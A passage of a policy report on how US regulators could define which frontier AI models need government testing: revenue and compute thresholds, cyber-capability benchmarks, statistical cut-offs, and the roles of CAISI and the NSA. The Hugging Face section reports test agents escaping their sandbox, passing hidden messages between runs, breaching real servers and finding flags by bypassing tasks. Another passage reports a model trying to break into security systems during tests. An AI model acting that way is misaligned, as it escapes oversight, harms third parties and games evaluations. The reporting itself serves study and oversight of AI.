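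The combination still leaves a gap for developers with little AI revenue. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and the final training run is a tenth of the total cost, such a developer might produce a model using ten times Anthropic's compute threshold for $700 million, and could still fall outside the framework. These figures are rough, and a company training several models at once would spend more, but the gap will widen if computing keeps getting cheaper.

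Research spending is also harder to verify than total revenue. Listed companies report what they spend on research, but generally not how much of it goes to AI, and a firm that designs chips, phones and models would have to divide its staff and equipment costs among them. Accountants also spread the cost of chips over several years, so a laboratory that buys $3 billion of chips with a five-year life and pays its researchers $300 million might record only $900 million of research costs a year. Anthropic's 2025 version, which mentioned capital spending, would have covered this laboratory. The 2026 version might not, depending on how the law defined spending. AI revenue is also hard to measure when a company builds a model into a search engine or an office suite and does not charge for it separately.

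### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and fine-tuned models

A company could try to avoid any size test by splitting itself up. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. A subsidiary with no sales is therefore a large developer if its parent earns $20 billion. The rule is less clear for joint ventures, because SB 53 does not define control. If two companies that each earn $20 billion own equal halves of a laboratory and neither controls it, their revenue may not count. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle deliberate evasion with methods they already use in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, especially because so few firms are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Their argument is persuasive for shell companies but less so for genuine joint ventures.

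Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, is harder to deal with. Appenzeller and Perault ask what a developer has spent if it puts $10 million into fine-tuning a model that cost someone else $40 million. The $10 million alone may greatly understate what the finished model can do, but counting all $50 million would hold a small company responsible for spending money it never had, and the company may be unable to find out the original figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave openly available resources out of the total, which favours the small company.

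SB 53 is also ambiguous about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. *More on SB 53* reads it as placing no duties on them, but a reader replied that the definition counts the original training run as well. Even if the reader is right, a startup with $30 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties.

The table applies three tests to hypothetical developers, each with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations. The parent companies have no AI business of their own.

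| Developer | SB 53's heavier duties | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory, no revenue, $2 billion a year on research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent laboratory, no revenue, $800 million a year on research | No | No | No |
| The same $800 million laboratory, owned by a parent with $20 billion in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| The same laboratory, owned equally by two such parents | Depends on control | No | No |
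| Startup with $30 million in revenue that fine-tuned an open model of this size | No | No | No |

### Who favours size tests

Appenzeller and Perault, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, want thresholds based on revenue. They argue that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, while a startup may have to spend heavily on training just to compete. They cite proposed thresholds of $5 million in Colorado and $100 billion in Texas, and consider the Colorado figure far too low.

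Some large laboratories also accept size thresholds. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law that is modelled on SB 53 and requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. In Congress, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used the same two figures as SB 53, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

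Critics suspect that established laboratories are proposing rules that suit them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentator's newsletter from September 2026, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could hold back new competitors. It acknowledges that the House bill it discusses limits continuing outside assessment to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could meet it soon, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

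Anthropic's proposed thresholds give the suspicion only limited support. Its test would cover Anthropic itself, and between 2025 and 2026 it raised the proposed revenue threshold fivefold, which would exempt smaller rivals. But it kept the alternative threshold of $1 billion in research spending, which would cover a well-funded challenger before it had much revenue. Compliance costs would also take a larger share of such a company's revenue. If they were $25 million a year, they would be 5% of $500 million in revenue but 0.25% of $10 billion.

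The investors and the laboratories are partly addressing different problems. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, while research spending indicates which can afford to build a frontier model. Neither shows whether a model can break into a power company's network, which is closer to what the federal government now wants to know. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on models' abilities and keep it up to date.

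## Setting the threshold by what a model can do in tests

The most direct way to find out whether a model can break into a computer network is to build a test network and let the model try. A capability threshold sorts models by the results of such tests, regardless of training cost or developer. The benchmark behind President Trump's June order is secret, but public tests from 2026 show roughly how such a threshold works and where it can go wrong.

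Anyone building one has to:

1. choose the danger to measure;
2. build tasks that stand in for it;
3. give the model enough tools, time and attempts to show its full ability;
4. set a cut-off;
5. decide, from the score and any other evidence, whether the model counts as covered;
6. test again after the developer changes the model.

### From a danger to a set of tasks

The order's text in the Federal Register describes the benchmark only in terms of "advanced cyber capabilities." Just Security considers this danger unusually testable, because testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it. It is harder to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since nobody can responsibly complete the attempt.

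The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before launch, has published the most about its methods. In many of its tasks, a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 such tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require the skills of an apprentice, 19 those of a practitioner, and 8 those of an expert with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos completed expert tasks 73% of the time.

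Small tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Other testers use real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and records how far it gets towards taking control. The FrontierCyber suite, from the security firm Irregular, has 226 challenges on ordinary software and hardware with no planted flaw, so the model may have to discover one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's September model solved 86 of these challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

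Realistic tests take a long time to build and may not stay hard for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a copy of a well-protected company network with no planted route through it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

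### Getting the model's best performance

A model that refuses a task or runs out of time will get a misleadingly low score, so testers try to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation. When UK AISI and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models in July, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the American models' scores show what they could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights.

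Test results also depend heavily on how much text a model may generate while it works. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps its smaller tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models across years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI allows 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects that scores would keep rising with a higher limit.

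Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts, because an attacker may need only one success. Mythos solved The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Kimi K3 solved the range once in ten attempts, and at that rate an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, which AISI's range did not penalize.

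### Where to put the cut-off

The last three columns apply three hypothetical rules to published scores. The results for The Last Ones show that the choice of cut-off strongly affects which models a rule covers.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Full solves in 10 attempts | Covered at half the steps on average? | Covered at one full solve? | Covered at five full solves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
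| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, later version | At least 19 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 got about equally far on average, but a rule based on one full solve would cover only Kimi K3. A rule requiring five full solves would not have covered the version of Mythos that alarmed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve in April. The scores alone don't show at what point a model becomes dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers find it hard both to set cyber thresholds and to judge whether a model has reached them.

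One way round this is to define the cut-off by comparison, for example by covering any model at least as capable as Mythos was in April. This requires a scale that keeps scores comparable when testers replace old tasks with harder ones. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method used in school examinations. On its cyber scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance of success becomes about 91%.

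A cut-off is easier to defend when it falls in a wide gap between models. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of cyber tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. A cut-off of 60% would fall between them, more than ten points from either score. With a cut-off of 45%, whether Opus 4.6 qualified for government testing could depend on its results on one or two tasks.

### Luck, error and the safety margin

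A benchmark is a sample of everything a model might try, so luck affects the score. Suppose the rule covers any model that solves at least half of 50 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 55%, meaning the share it would solve of all tasks of this kind, ought to pass the cut-off. Its score will vary around 55% with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/50) ≈ 7 percentage points

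where p is the true success rate and n the number of tasks. The cut-off is only five points away, so the model will solve fewer than 25 tasks about one time in five. With 200 tasks the standard deviation halves to 3.5 points, and the model falls short about 7% of the time.

The opposite error happens when a model with a true success rate of 45% scores above the cut-off by chance. Adding a safety margin, which means setting the cut-off below the level that worries the government, reduces the number of models that reach that level but go undetected. It also increases the number that are flagged without reaching it.

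| Test and cut-off | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of covering the 45% model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 25 correct | 20% | 28% |
| 200 tasks, 100 correct | 7% | 9% |
| 50 tasks, 20 correct | 1% | 80% |
| 200 tasks, 96 correct | 2% | 22% |

With 50 tasks, lowering the cut-off to 20 almost eliminates misses, but the testers would also cover most models slightly below the line. A longer test gives nearly the same protection with a much smaller margin. If a developer could appeal by demanding a second test on new tasks and counting the lower score, the 20% chance in the first row would rise to roughly 35%.

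Under the June order, covering a harmless model can delay the developer by up to 30 days and uses some of the testers' time. That delay is significant because a tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days. Missing a dangerous model can do much more harm, because defenders lose their head start. This favours a wide margin as long as designation leads only to a short review. If a law let officials block covered models, a false alarm would do more damage and the case for a wide margin would weaken.

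Real tests are less reliable than these percentages suggest, because the calculation assumes that success on each task is independent. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve the same browser engine, so a model that understands how the engine works may do well on many of them. AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall cyber rating a wider margin of error because they had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. Differences between the newest models ought to show on tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, but AISI has only six small tasks of that length.

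Adding more tasks will not correct a flaw in the test itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. These conditions made the range easier to attack than a comparable real network. Yet AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a larger budget or better supporting software might have improved them. The score could therefore overstate the danger to a real company and still understate what the model can do.

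### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI has applied a capability threshold of its own. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things with no human help beyond a stated goal. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

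On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra's early results were so strong that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It also told the Trump administration that it would delay the release, which a White House official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This standard sets a safety margin in words, because the developer takes precautions once it can no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

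Fuller testing took a little over three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions during training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

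Irregular tested the same model and agreed that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both accounts may be accurate if the testers understood "hardened" differently. A threshold defined in words lets experts consider evidence that no single score captures, but it also leads to disputes over terms such as "hardened" and "many". A federal agency that used one would need to define those terms or explain its reasoning in each case.

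A decision on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In AISI's first tests, Mythos could not complete the institute's "Cooling Tower" range. A later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. An agency would therefore need rules on which changes, such as further training or access to new tools, call for a new test.

### Finding out which models to test

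If the threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, someone has to test the model to learn whether it meets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien explain in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that the June framework leaves it to developers to start the process, which they can do by asking the government to assess a model. A developer that has run only a few cyber tests, or only short ones, may not realize that it should ask.

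The bluntest solution is to give the government access to "all" AI models, as the NSA's deputy director wants. That could mean hundreds of models, most of them nowhere near the frontier. The main obstacle is staff time, because someone has to arrange secure access to each model, get the best performance out of it and examine the results, and expert assessments like OpenAI's take weeks. The computing for an automated test is a smaller obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so ten runs would cost about $1,700.

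A two-stage design reduces the work by using the kind of initial filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. Training compute or research spending determines which developers must submit a model, and a test then determines which of those models are covered. A designer can set the filter well below the frontier because submitting a model for a few days of automated tests is a modest burden.

However, the errors of the two stages add up. Suppose ten of 300 new models in a year are dangerous. If the filter selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, and the test identifies 80% of those nine, about seven dangerous models end up covered and about three do not. Even a perfect test would miss the one that the filter left out. A law could address this by letting officials require a test for a model below the filter based on other evidence, such as a strong score on a public benchmark. The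 European Commission can similarly designate models below its compute threshold.

The filter also works only if developers must submit the models that cross it for testing. Under the voluntary June order, developers in effect decide for themselves which models to submit. OpenAI's conduct over Astra suggests that a careful company can do this well. Just Security objects that a voluntary scheme cannot compel a developer that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating.

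### Dangers outside a cyber benchmark

A model can be dangerous without being good at hacking, so a cyber threshold could miss it. In April OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of concerns about biological misuse. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described AI systems that outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

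Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who contributed to Rosen and O'Brien's analysis, would add two things to the test for a covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research without human help. British testers already measure some of these abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, along with simplified tests of whether a model can do AI research or copy itself onto other computers. For a general-purpose model, a cyber threshold may still give a rough warning about its other abilities, because models that improve at hacking have often improved at other things too, but it gives much less assurance about specialised models.

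The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. OpenAI gave two models very hard hacking tasks and left security systems within reach that they might try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried. A capability threshold would rank Astra as more dangerous, which is right if the concern is criminal use but may be wrong if the concern is a model exceeding its instructions. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

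### Foreign and open-weight models

Developers outside the United States have little reason to submit models to the NSA. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of its target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. Such results help defenders anticipate what to expect, but they come too late to affect the release.

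The delay matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. AISI estimated this summer that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI found a similar gap, judging GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June, comparable to Opus 4.6, released in February. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

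A capability threshold for American models can give defenders a few months' warning before the same capabilities become available to everyone, which is useful if they spend that time repairing their systems. The threshold cannot stop those capabilities from spreading, and a longer review of American models would not help if a comparable foreign model was already available for download.

### The Hugging Face breach and internal models

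In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21 and published a full account in August.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark of hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full ability. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. Agents (copies of a model working on their own over many steps) found a flaw in that service and used it to get online. They also left messages for one another, sharing discoveries between tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

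OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents couldn't solve them properly, so they looked for the answers. On July 10 one found exposed passwords for Hugging Face accounts. Over the next two days agents exploited unknown flaws in the site and gained administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and downloaded four private code repositories.

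Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own tests only on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity on its network. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not understand what this meant.

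The June framework would probably have missed this model. Its 30-day window comes before the developer shares a model with trusted partners, and an internal research model has no such date. Training compute would not have singled it out either, since OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product. Joe O'Brien, who co-wrote the analysis of the order, had recommended in June that the NSA consider models never intended for release. A rule that included them would need an earlier trigger, such as when a company first lets a model work unsupervised for long periods or begins testing it with safeguards off.

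The breach also began in a test, so earlier testing carries risks too. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had broken into real systems during tests before release. AISI also reported an incident in an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Whichever agency tests covered models will need to isolate them well, have people watch the runs, and check how the models got their answers. Many of the agents on ExploitGym had already worked out the correct flag from public code, so a tester who looked only at the flags would have credited them with solving tasks they had bypassed.

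### Secret and public benchmarks

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench illustrates the case for keeping test tasks secret. Once tasks are public, they can end up in training data, and a developer that wants to avoid designation could also train a model to fail them. A good hacking benchmark may also contain unpatched software flaws that attackers could use. For this reason, Irregular withheld the technical details of what Astra found.

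Keeping a benchmark secret protects it only partly. A developer that submits several models and learns which ones the NSA designated can work out roughly where the cut-off is. If the tests run on the developer's own servers, its staff may be able to see the tasks. Even if the tasks stayed secret, the NSA would have to replace them regularly as models improve.

Because of the secrecy, developers may not learn that a model is covered until they are nearly ready to release it. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could mean a detailed report or almost nothing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that talks about the next steps were under way.

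People outside government cannot check an NSA designation for mistakes the way they could check Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics of that claim could point to GPT-5.5's similar scores on several benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no independent expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, check the assessments.

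Some classified results have come out anyway. At a Senate hearing in June, Mark Warner said, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official later confirmed to reporters that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment. Outsiders can't judge how alarming the result was without knowing what access the model had and how many systems it attacked. The same month, Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI did publish the Kimi K3 assessment in July, though Kimi K3 is a Chinese model.

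AISI keeps many of its tasks private but publishes their number and difficulty, the token limits, the scores and the known weaknesses of each test. The NSA could adopt a similar compromise, and could also publish its safety margin and examples of retired tasks. The cut-off is harder to publish, because a developer that knew it could aim just below it. But the agency could disclose how often it expects to miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one without revealing any tasks.

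## Which federal body could do the testing

Six parts of the US government could plausibly test frontier models: CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury, the Energy Department, and the White House offices that handle technology and cybersecurity. CAISI has been the government's main tester of unreleased models, but the June order gave the NSA the power to decide which models count as covered. Some officials were upset because they thought the order assigned a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

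Under the June order, none of the six bodies can require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so the third column of the table lists any other influence each one has.

| Body | Main mission | Influence over developers | Technical staff and money | Classified information | Openness | Conflicting duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Measurement, testing and voluntary standards | Voluntary agreements | Respected but small team; $10 million appropriated for 2026 | Some testing in classified settings | Used to publish widely; restricted since June 2026 | Its department promotes sales of American AI |
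| NSA | Foreign intelligence and cybersecurity | Designates covered models | Large staff; secret budget | Extensive | Very little | Also exploits software flaws to gather intelligence |
| CISA | Defence of civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Little | Has lost roughly a third of its staff since early 2025 | Some | Regular public warnings about flaws | Few |
| Treasury | Public finances and financial stability | Good contacts with banks and other companies | No AI testing centre of its own | Some | Limited | May put the needs of banks first |
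| Energy | Nuclear weapons, energy and science | Research partnerships | Very large laboratories, mostly busy with other work | Extensive on nuclear weapons | Publishes science; keeps weapons work secret | Relies on AI companies as research partners |
| White House offices | Advice and coordination | Access to the President | Few specialists; several recent departures | Extensive | Limited | Also promote the AI industry |

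### CAISI under three names

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute was part of NIST, which does not regulate AI companies. In 2024 the institute made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST also lists joint work with the British institute and draft guidance for developers from this period. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched an international network of similar bodies in the same period.

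In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had too long been used "under the guise of national security". A few days earlier, he told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

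CAISI's work changed less than the language used to describe it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The centre also gained some duties related more to competition than safety. Its own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among them assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

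In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. Four days after he started, the White House asked him to resign. A Commerce official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

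Under Fall, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all five leading American developers were now offering early access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings. White House officials soon had CAISI take the announcement down while they finished the executive order.

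In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing". CAISI's arrangements partly support this, since evaluators from other agencies can take part in its tests and it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. But a joint effort does not require CAISI to stop publishing, and a national security memorandum from the same week as the order left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

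The halt did not stop CAISI's assessments of Chinese models. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and concluded in NIST's published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. UK AISI and CAISI followed with their joint report on Kimi K3 on July 23 and updated it in August. But the work on Chinese models also seems to have narrowed. In a letter published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate".

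Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, was already reviewing candidates. Commerce expected to name a director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the centre as still without a permanent leader.

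By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. According to CNA, a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, White House involvement began at about the time Burns was removed.

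The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November, in which two former officials said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes a legal transfer, and CAISI remains part of Commerce. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Defenders answer that a small centre close to the President might gain prominence and money. Both could happen, because officials who take test results directly to the President's advisers can also receive instructions from them about how to handle those results.

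CAISI is still publishing guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives someone attempting a task. The centre has issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. But in early December, the newest assessment of a particular model on NIST's list of AI news was still the one of Kimi K3. Outside experts can therefore examine how CAISI thinks testers should work, but not what it found when it tested recent American models.

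### Ten million dollars and no statute

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's resources this year at about $15 million, because it is also spending half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

Most of the cost of testing is staff. If an employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million covers 40 of them and leaves nothing for computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. CAISI has still recruited well. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at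 OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI and its duties into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also authorise up to $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

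Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to House rules, which stop a new bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. That cap matters as much as the budget, because a centre with $100 million but few posts for specialists would have to buy most of its expertise from contractors.

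The funding has support in both parties and the White House. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have backed the larger figure. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Kratsios told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He also said the government needed an organisation able to attract talented people for limited "tours of duty".

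Codification would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or quietly let it shrink, and the added security might help it attract better applicants. But it would not oblige federal agencies or developers to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer considers the lack of any such legal duty the centre's main weakness. During the dispute over Anthropic's models in June, CAISI appears to have tested the model shortly before it went offline, but officials elsewhere made the decision and the tests seem to have had little influence.

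### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of a better-funded civilian tester without regulatory powers. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be a little under $90 million if it was comparing with the full $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

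OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that the American tests are worse, because developers choose what to print and CAISI may have given them findings that nobody wanted to disclose. It is stronger evidence that the British institute has more influence, because its work reaches readers who can check it and learn from it.

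The institute also has close ties to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The British arrangement suggests that a civilian laboratory can draw on much of an intelligence service's knowledge while continuing to publish, although American debates often present a choice between an open civilian laboratory and a well-informed intelligence service.

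The US would find it difficult to copy the British institute, because a prime minister normally controls a majority in Parliament and can settle disputes between departments more easily than a president, who shares power over budgets with Congress. Even with the same budget, an American centre could lose a dispute with the Treasury Secretary.

### The NSA's knowledge of real attacks

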